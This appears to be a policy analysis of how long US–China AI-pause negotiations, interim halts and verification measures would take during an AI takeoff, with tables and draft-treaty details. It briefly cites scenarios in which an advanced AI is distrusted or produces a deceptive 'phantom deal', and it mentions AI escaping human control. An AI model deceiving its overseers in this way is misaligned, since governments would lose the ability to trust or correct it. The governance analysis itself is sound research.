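The independence assumption may not hold, because fear of AI may depend on the takeoff itself. If governments become alarmed only halfway through, a three-year takeoff leaves them eighteen months and a ten-year takeoff leaves them five years. Using Guest's median, this delay lowers the range for Davidson's research takeoff from 39–74% to 21–58%. In *AI 2027*, the White House understands the situation roughly halfway through, five months into a nine-month takeoff.

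A very fast takeoff could also frighten leaders into negotiating faster than they ever have, which would make an agreement during a short takeoff more feasible than the table suggests. It is unclear which effect is larger.

More importantly, governments can change the length of takeoff while they negotiate. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* depends on this. How much time an interim pause adds depends heavily on whether one country or several take part, and on whether it is a full stop or a slowdown.

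### Does a pause by one country buy six months or twelve?

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company catches up. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The two estimates can be reconciled by asking how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, which slows as the gap closes. Gan holds the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed fixed and varies the mix:

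| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 6.0 months |

MIRI's six months thus matches the figure Gan's model gives for a follower that copies nothing. The real figure for China probably lies between the two, because its companies both copy and do their own research.

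The leader can also lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's main example, it rises to 14.9 months if better security halves the rate of copying, and to 13.5 months if chip restrictions, for instance, slow the follower's own research by a quarter. A leader planning to pause alone therefore has a reason to tighten security and export controls beforehand. But it would be doing this just before asking the follower for a favour, and a government subject to these measures might doubt that the pause was meant in good faith.

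Neither six nor twelve months is long enough for an ordinary negotiation. If the pause begins at the risk awareness moment, the chance of signing an agreement under Guest's curve is negligible within six months and 0.05% within twelve. Under the faster curve, whose median is eighteen months, the chance is 0.5% within six months and 17% within twelve.

A long pause by one country can also prevent the agreement it was meant to make time for. In Gan's main example, affordable monitoring deters cheating only if the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. The leader starts twelve months ahead and loses a month of that lead for every month it pauses alone. After about 5.1 months, the follower is too close for a mutual pause to hold, even if it agrees to join. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that deadline to about 8.5 months (this reference's own arithmetic).

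The deadline is a problem for Kokotajlo's newer idea that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because China would have only a few months to accept. Guest estimated a probability of about 70% that if American policymakers had a risk awareness moment, Chinese policymakers would have one within a year. A year would be too long in this example, so the United States would have to persuade or compensate a Chinese government that was not yet alarmed about the risks.

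In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American company locks down a model it distrusts, spends the autumn of 2027 building a safer and weaker one, and loses its lead. When the American and Chinese governments discuss a deal in December, their AIs are about equally capable.

Agreements between equals are possible but fragile in Gan's model. If a cheater would need the equivalent of the first twelve months of full-speed takeoff progress to gain a decisive lead, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, but if the first six months' worth would be enough, it cannot hold at all. The leader therefore has the best chance of a stable deal while it is still ahead, when domestic critics will also question why it is making concessions.

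### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader with no partner can gain more time by slowing down than by stopping. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. A leader that slows to that pace is never overtaken, because copying the leader cannot put the follower ahead. Research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so the leader can cut the share of chips it uses for capability research from 50% to 0.85% and still reach the end of takeoff first.

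Takeoff then lasts 46.9 months instead of 18, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. On Guest's curve, the chance that an agreement is signed in time rises from 1% to 48%, even though no one else has agreed to anything.

This result depends heavily on how much the follower copies. If it copies nothing, it finishes its own takeoff in month 24 whatever the leader does, so the leader can stretch the process to only about 24 months (this reference's own arithmetic). The chance of signing an agreement then falls to 5%. The slowdown also lets the gap between leader and follower shrink each month, which leaves little room for a mutual pause later.

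The leader's slowdown alone also doesn't make the world much safer, because the follower is still racing. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race and 72% if the leader slows down this much but keeps the share of its computing power for safety research at 5%. If the leader instead uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety, the chance falls to 41% and the takeoff lasts about 33 months. These probabilities come from an illustrative scenario with a very high starting risk, so the order of the options is more informative than the percentages. A slowdown seems worthwhile only if the leader uses the freed computing power for safety or the extra time produces a treaty.

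### What changes when both countries stop

If China matches an American halt immediately, the gap between them stays the same and the pause can last longer than a year. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. A leader pausing alone would be overtaken if it continued past month 12, but a mutual pause could continue to 24 months, which lowers the chance to 7%.

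That 7% depends on the assumption that the first country to complete its takeoff can end the danger from the second, for example with a defensive intervention. If the second country's takeoff instead continues to its end, the chance after the same pause is 79%. A pause followed by an uncontrolled restart may therefore achieve almost nothing, and the main argument for an interim pause is what governments negotiate during it.

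The United States and China can wait only so long for other countries to join a halt. Scher and colleagues think that if the two halted without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with them in a couple of years. That period starts when the two countries stop, and the chance that a treaty is signed within two years is 5% using Guest's median, or 75% using the eighteen-month median. So unless talks go quickly, the halt has to spread to other countries before there is a treaty for them to join.

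MIRI's researchers expect nearly all states to follow the United States and China into an agreement, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions for those that refuse. The chip supply chain gives the two countries leverage, although most of the companies in it are elsewhere. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would also begin with the two governments and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain.

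### What is left after the pause

Chips keep accumulating during a pause unless governments limit them too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out what follows: the next milestone arrives late by the full length of the pause, but the end of takeoff is delayed by less, because companies restart with more computing power. With the 18-month takeoff equation and computing power that doubles every six months, the numbers are stark (this reference's own arithmetic):

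| Pause at the start of takeoff | Takeoff ends in | Time left after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | 18 months |
| 6 months | Month 20.4 | 14.4 months |
| 12 months | Month 23.2 | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | Month 30.5 | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | Month 39.6 | 3.6 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, but it gives governments a full year in which models stay as they are, which is what matters to negotiators. However, if the talks fail after three years, the rest of takeoff lasts less than four months.

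Freezing the number of chips would preserve the original 18 months. Plan A's kill switches would also remove the extra speed if they destroyed nearly all the computing power countries had added under the deal.

Faster progress after a pause can reduce the total risk of catastrophe. In the model in *Risk Ceilings*, a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe, while companies wait. This increase is small because early AI models are fairly safe. The pause then lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201 because companies spend less time running each of the more dangerous AI models. If the pause starts at month 12.8, when companies hold a more dangerous AI model, it adds as much risk as it removes. Starting later raises the total risk.

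If danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress, even an early pause could backfire in this way. People who worry about a "compute overhang" have this in mind. An early start is better on both counts, but governments then have to stop while the systems still look manageable, before people have seen much to frighten them.

### Could AI speed up the diplomacy?

Guest's four-year figure already allows for a medium amount of help from AI. A larger allowance might be reasonable, because a government at the start of a takeoff would have much stronger models than those of 2023.

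MacAskill and Moorhouse are more doubtful in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They accept that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but argue that good decisions would still be "bottlenecked by the speed of human brains and pace of institutional schedules". They liken a century of technological change in one decade to a century at the normal pace in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

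If the Cuban missile crisis had run ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from Moscow. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. An AI adviser could have laid out the options in seconds, but the president would still have needed time to change his mind.

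Institutional schedules are just as hard to shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Many treaties have similar delays. The CTBT, for example, can enter into force only 180 days after the last required ratification. Governments can set shorter periods in a new agreement, but an AI cannot shorten the ones that domestic law already requires.

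The INF Treaty gives some idea of how much of a negotiation AI could speed up. The treaty was signed nine months after the Soviet Union offered a separate deal. AI might have cut that to three or four months by drafting clauses, checking them for loopholes and testing inspection procedures. It would have done little to shorten the previous five years, when the two governments did not yet want the same thing.

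*AI 2027* makes the same point in its slower ending. By December 2027, AI does all the AI research in the US and China, and both countries have been working on technology to verify a deal. China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the governments do nothing, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither is convinced that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. A scenario is weak evidence about diplomacy, but *AI 2027* could have had advanced AIs solve the problem at this point and treats it as more realistic that they wouldn't.

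Two months later in the story, an American AI is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, which is the milestone that ends the eighteen-month test takeoff. An AI that negotiates better than the best diplomats therefore arrives, almost by definition, only at the end of that takeoff, and governments would have to rely on weaker advisers until then.

Governments would also have to trust the models not to produce something like the phantom deal in the scenario's other ending. A government that cannot tell whether its most advanced model is safe has no good way to tell whether the treaty that model drafted is safe. Older, better-understood models would be a wiser choice for drafting, though they would be slower.

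If AI shortened Guest's median by another year, the chance of signature within three years would double from 25% to 50%, while the chance within one year would stay below 1%. It therefore seems that help from AI could matter a great deal in a medium-length takeoff but hardly at all in a very short one.

### Which stages have to come first

If signature takes years and a pause has to start within months, governments cannot follow the usual order. The estimates above set a rough timetable for an eighteen-month takeoff, counted from the day the United States stops:

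| Deadline | What has to happen by then | Why |
|---|---|---|
| About month 5 | China matches the halt | After that, the follower is too close for affordable monitoring to deter cheating |
| About month 19, if both stopped on the same day | Limits on new chips, cheaper monitoring or joint safety research | Otherwise enforcement stops being credible |
| About month 24 | Other capable countries join | The next closest developer catches up |
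| Month 48 | Signature, at Guest's median pace | |

The deadlines come from different models and none is precise, but signature comes so long after the others that moderate errors would not change the order. An agreement in principle has to come first, and both governments have to back it up immediately with orders to their own companies. Each can issue these orders under domestic law, without waiting for the other's parliament.

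Crude verification has to follow within weeks, well before the governments sign an agreement, because neither would rely on a halt it could not check. The governments would declare their data centres, admit inspectors and cut the fast connections between groups of chips. They would also have to decide how to respond to a breach.

The agreement's rules could be short. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. No one could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips, and devices on the chips would later do some of the inspection. A two-member council of the United States and China could change the thresholds without renegotiating the whole agreement.

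These measures are parts of a proposed permanent treaty, but most would also work as interim rules. The thresholds would need regular tightening as algorithms improve, and they would not cover research by existing models. The proposed treaty would also restrict that kind of research, which is harder to define and much harder to inspect. An interim deal might have to omit this restriction at first and allow progress to continue at a slower pace.

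Signature and entry into force come last in this order, so the treaty would mostly put existing practice into law. That would still be worth doing, because an informal halt lasts only as long as the leaders who ordered it want it to.

The hardest part of the order is letting foreign inspectors in before the agreement enters into force, which happened under none of the six treaties. The five-month deadline is also tight by the standards of current diplomacy, since the American and Chinese governments needed about four months just to start their dialogue on AI.

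## What would have to exist before takeoff begins?

If governments start preparing only when takeoff begins, they could spend most of an 18-month takeoff on work they might have finished earlier. They can estimate roughly when they would have to start by counting back from the last day an agreement would be useful.

### Counting back from the last useful day

Suppose takeoff lasts 18 months and the usable window closes at month 15. By Gan's equation, AI is then about halfway from the Automated Coder to surpassing top human experts, and three months remain to catch and respond to a breach. If verification starts working six months after signature, governments must sign by month 9. If negotiations take four years, Guest's median, they must start 39 months before takeoff. If they take 18 months, they must start nine months before it.

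If the window again closes five sixths of the way through a three-year takeoff, at month 30, the deadline for signing is month 24. A four-year negotiation would have to start two years before takeoff begins, while an 18-month negotiation could start six months into it.

Six months is a reasonable figure for a chip count that governments have partly prepared. An unprepared count might take 12 months, and secure processors take about 30 if development starts only at signature. The table gives the latest workable dates for each, with negative months falling before takeoff (this reference's own arithmetic):

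| Takeoff | Verification takes | Sign by | Start, if reaching signature takes four years | Start, if it takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months, window closes at month 15 | 6 months | Month 9 | Month −39 | Month −9 |
| | 12 months | Month 3 | Month −45 | Month −15 |
| | 30 months | Month −15 | Month −63 | Month −33 |
| Three years, window closes at month 30 | 6 months | Month 24 | Month −24 | Month 6 |
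| | 12 months | Month 18 | Month −30 | Month 0 |
| | 30 months | Month 0 | Month −48 | Month −18 |

Cutting the negotiation from four years to 18 months saves 30 months in every row. Developing secure processors beforehand reduces their lead time from about 30 months to 12, saving another 18.

The following dates assume that takeoff begins at the end of 2028. That is generous, because Kokotajlo expects AI to automate all AI research then, and the Automated Coder would come earlier. With six months for verification, a four-year negotiation should have started in September 2025 for an 18-month takeoff, and should start in December 2026 for a three-year one. An 18-month negotiation could wait until March 2028 for the shorter takeoff or June 2029 for the longer one. If Trump and Xi opened serious talks in Miami this December and negotiated at Guest's pace, they would be over a year late for the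 18-month takeoff and just in time for the three-year one.

If a government plans around a median date for takeoff, there is about a 50% chance that takeoff will begin earlier. It would need to start well before these deadlines to have a comfortable margin.

### Six things to have ready

| What has to exist | What it shortens | Time to prepare | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft text | Time to signature | Perhaps months, with technical annexes taking longest | Private drafts only |
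| A register of chips and data centres | Time to working verification | Up to a year | No register shared by the two governments |
| Tested equipment and trained inspectors | Time to working verification | Several months to two years for equipment, about five months for a first team of inspectors | Research and early development, but no inspectorate |
| Laws that make companies report incidents | Detection | Depends on legislatures | No matching rules in the two countries |
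| An agreed trigger for a pause | The decision to pause | Unknown | None announced |
| A procedure for deciding what is banned | Time to signature, and decisions after it | Can be written with the text | On paper only |

The five-month figure for inspectors comes from the American agency that prepared for the INF Treaty, which could recruit military staff who already knew about missiles. Inspectors who understand AI chips may be harder to find.

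### A text to start from

Scher and colleagues published a detailed draft agreement in November 2025, with fifteen articles and commentary on the precedents for each. It would create a coalition of states led by the United States and China, which would be the first two members of its Executive Council. The council could act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate chip tracking, inspections and controls on research. Its head could change a training limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

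The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and sets a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of existing models. Many large models are already public, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could try to stop major upgrades. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list.

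Governments would still have to negotiate much of the agreement. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and leave many technical details to unwritten annexes. These would define an AI chip precisely and explain how inspectors should monitor permitted training runs, watch chip factories and certify that old chips have been destroyed. Governments would also have to settle who else joins the council and what evidence would justify lifting the ban. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but its status is disputed, so the draft's commentary suggests that it could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the NPT.

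The draft also has no article on ratification or entry into force. Unless negotiators added one, the agreement would bind no state until every negotiating state had consented, which is the Vienna Convention's default rule.

Scher and colleagues defend leaving details for later by pointing to the NPT, whose members each negotiated inspection arrangements separately. Those arrangements took richer countries an average of 9.4 years in Guest's data, so drafting a treaty in advance will save much less time if its annexes still have to be written.

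Even people with the same goal have not settled who should be in charge. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its wording with the November draft. But it would set up an international agency with a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions would need only a majority. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law, and a government lawyer would probably change a good deal in either version.

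An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), leaves even more undecided. It proposes the same ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, but its members would promise only to negotiate in good faith over an agency to verify compliance. Governments could sign such a treaty sooner but would then have to wait longer before they could rely on it.

### Finding the chips before anyone signs

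The November draft gives states 120 days after entry into force to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and move it into a facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find the large clusters first and to need up to two years for the smallest. Their deadlines closely follow how quickly a hidden cluster could complete a banned training run:

| Cluster size, in H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for monitoring such clusters |
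|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Two years | Year 2 |

The first two deadlines can be met only with preparation. By the time the agreement took effect, national authorities would need to be monitoring clusters of more than 1,000 chips already. They would also need to have trained staff and chosen secure buildings to receive chips from smaller sites. AI companies that knew an agreement was coming could install cameras and bandwidth limiters themselves, so that inspectors would only have to check them.

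Governments could begin much of this work on their own. They could map known data centres, collect sales records and investigate smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China by late 2025. Anyone who assembled 100,000 of them in one place could complete a banned run in under three hours. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, which makes such a run less likely but the chips harder to find.

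In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) said that finding large data centres was definitely feasible but that finding smaller ones was less clearly so. He hoped that most companies would obey a law requiring them to report their chips. Even if they did, the other government would still want to know whether the state itself was hiding any.

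### Equipment that both sides have tried to break

Guest's 2023 list of useful preparations puts methods for monitoring computing power first, because he thought governments could not enforce an agreement like CHARTS without them. Kokotajlo has a similar priority. Rodriguez and Cox report that he wants engineers to build and test verification devices now, including kits that would restrict existing data centres to running models. The AI Futures Project estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

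Harack and colleagues think engineers might need as little as several months to design, build and install devices that sit outside the AI chip. These devices can use older, simpler components, which rival governments could examine or even manufacture together. They could not fully inspect a cutting-edge chip without destroying it.

One such device would sit in a data centre's network and record a "cryptographic commitment" for all data passing through it, a short code that reveals nothing about the data but lets the owner prove later that a file is the original. The owner would then send the files to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the codes and test whether the work had followed the rules, without showing the files to either government.

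Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are still unknown. They recommend building the network devices and planning the neutral data centre now. They also want researchers to find out whether the privacy features already built into some leading AI chips can withstand a very sophisticated attack. If so, governments could use those features for part of the job without waiting for new hardware.

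Several months therefore looks like a best case, and it is safer to plan for the one to two years that Scher and Thiergart allow for developing secure processors. In August 2025, Scher still described this area as early-stage research. A crude prototype that American and Chinese engineers had both tried to defeat would probably be more useful to negotiators than a better design that only one side had tested.

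Some of the easiest steps require no new technology. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can enter later without seeing it. Moving a data centre after a treaty is signed would be much slower than choosing a different site today.

### Domestic rules, a trigger and a way to decide

Governments cannot respond to a milestone that a company reaches in private. According to Triolo, the US-China incident channel would need, among other things, domestic reporting rules that neither country has established yet. Scher and colleagues also recommend that American AI companies confidentially tell key officials about all important advances. Such rules would help governments detect milestones sooner, and each country could adopt them without the other's agreement.

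Kokotajlo's proposal to regulate American companies first would go further. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it includes chip tracking, whistleblower protections, more AI expertise in government, and limits on how companies use their computing power, for example at least 80% for serving customers and at most 20% for research and development.

The 80/20 rule could provide time as well as information. In Gan's main example, a company uses half its computing power to make AI more capable. Cutting that to 20% from the start would lengthen an 18-month takeoff to about 23.5 months and move its halfway point from month 15 to month 20 (this reference's own arithmetic). If the usable window closed at that halfway point, governments would have five more months to sign. But this assumes the leading companies in other countries slow down too, which domestic law cannot guarantee.

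A trigger for a pause would be a test governments had agreed on in advance, such as whether an AI can do all the coding at an AI company. Agreeing early matters because, in Gan's equation, a freeze on computing power loses almost two thirds of its benefit if it comes six months late.

Companies would have a reason to report results just short of the trigger, so officials would need their own tests. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping parts of these tests secret so that developers cannot prepare for them. Governments would also need to know that they could carry out a pause. Miotti proposes that every country regularly rehearse stopping a training run and cutting off access to a dangerous model. The mock inspections held before the INF Treaty took effect are a good precedent for practising this early.

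The November draft's dispute procedure is very fast by treaty standards. A government accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council ordered an inspection, inspectors would get access within 24 hours. The process could take about a week, plus the time the council spent deliberating.

That argument could go on indefinitely, because an inspection requires consensus and the council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own site. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, a majority of the 15 members could order an inspection. Neither power could stop it alone, and both might refuse to join for that reason.

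The November draft offers a way around a deadlock. A state with credible evidence that another is working towards superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" against it, such as sabotaging its AI projects through cyberattacks, seizing its chips or destroying them by military force. Except in emergencies, the state would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions. The council would review any Protective Action afterwards. These actions might deter cheating, but they are a dangerous substitute for a working procedure. Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing before takeoff on what counts as credible evidence.

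### Could preparation lock in the wrong agreement?

A treaty written in 2025 may not suit the AI of 2028. If algorithms have kept tripling in efficiency each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in November 2026 produces what would have taken three times as many operations when the draft came out. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³.

A bigger problem is that the November draft mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues say governments would also have to control how people use existing models once any of them could substantially automate AI development. Takeoff as measured from the Automated Coder begins at about that point. If governments started using the draft on the first day of takeoff, one of its main assumptions would already be failing.

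Some preparations stay useful much longer than others. Almost any agreement that limits computing needs a chip register and people who know how to inspect a data centre. That includes the halt proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Plan A and Finke's cap on training. Numerical limits go out of date quickly, which is why the November draft lets officials change them. Devices that only distinguish training a model from running one are riskier to develop in advance, because they would not detect an existing model doing AI research.

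This objection is a good reason to prepare the register and inspectors before settling on the exact ban, but it does little to justify preparing nothing.

### Should governments keep their options open?

A government may prefer to wait until it knows how dangerous AI is and which safety measures work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* expects that some states will want smaller steps that make a halt possible later without stopping research yet. It advises against this because, in its view, AI development is already out of hand and the evidence may not become much clearer in time. Scher compares continued development to driving towards a cliff in fog, without knowing where the edge is.

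Even people who reject that argument because they think takeoff is far away have reason to support most of the six items, which leave governments free to decide against a halt. A country can count its chips, train inspectors and require incident reports, then still allow every training run it likes, but waiting can remove options. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread to more places and that governments may begin building secret data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

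Preparation still carries security risks. A rival could use a full list of data centres to decide where to spy or strike, so a government might reasonably refuse to share one before a deal. Each country could compile its own list now and exchange it at signature, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missile sites under the INF Treaty.

### Do drafts matter without political will?

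Three years after Miotti's draft, governments have not begun negotiating a binding limit. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and Harack and colleagues say that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project's writers give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance.

These are serious reasons to doubt that any particular draft will be used. They are weaker reasons not to write one, because drafting takes little effort and political will can arise suddenly. In 2023, Guest suggested that about eight of the roughly 100 people in his part of the AI governance field should work full-time on international AI safety agreements for the next two years. He wanted them to develop concrete proposals and watch for an opening. He thought a serious campaign for an agreement would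 need 20 to 30 people.

Guest also listed ways to make that opening more likely. Technical experts in the United States and China could work towards a shared understanding of how AI might escape human control. The two governments could also build trust by keeping smaller promises first, for instance on autonomous weapons, though he was much less sure how useful this would be.

Scher and colleagues describe a similar gradual path, which they call hypothetical. It starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries then set up secure communication channels, confidentially exchange information about data centres and give advance notice of large training runs. They negotiate limits and test the methods for checking them only after taking these steps.

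As of November 2026, the United States and China are still near the beginning of that path. They have started a dialogue and promised an incident channel, but have not announced any exchange of data-centre locations or notice of training runs. At the past year's pace, the gradual route would be too slow for an 18-month takeoff starting in 2028. It would work much better if the two governments developed the treaty text and inspection equipment at the same time instead of waiting for each step to succeed.

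### What if takeoff will be slow?

Someone certain of a ten-year takeoff would be right to see less urgency. By this reference's own arithmetic, if the usable window closed five sixths of the way through, at month 100, and verification took six months, governments could begin a four-year negotiation as late as month 46 and finish in time.

Few people can be that certain. A person who gives a three-year takeoff a 25% chance and waits until month 46 accepts a 25% chance of opening talks ten months after takeoff ends. Waiting for early evidence helps only a little, because fast and slow takeoffs can look similar at first.

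The amount of computing power to find also grows each year. In Gan's main example, it doubles every six months, so a two-year delay in starting a register leaves sixteen times as much to track. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. A hidden cluster large enough for a dangerous training run is just as dangerous if the rest of the world has a hundred times as many chips. This is their reply to some people who conclude that governments need only monitor new production, because new chips would soon outnumber the old ones.
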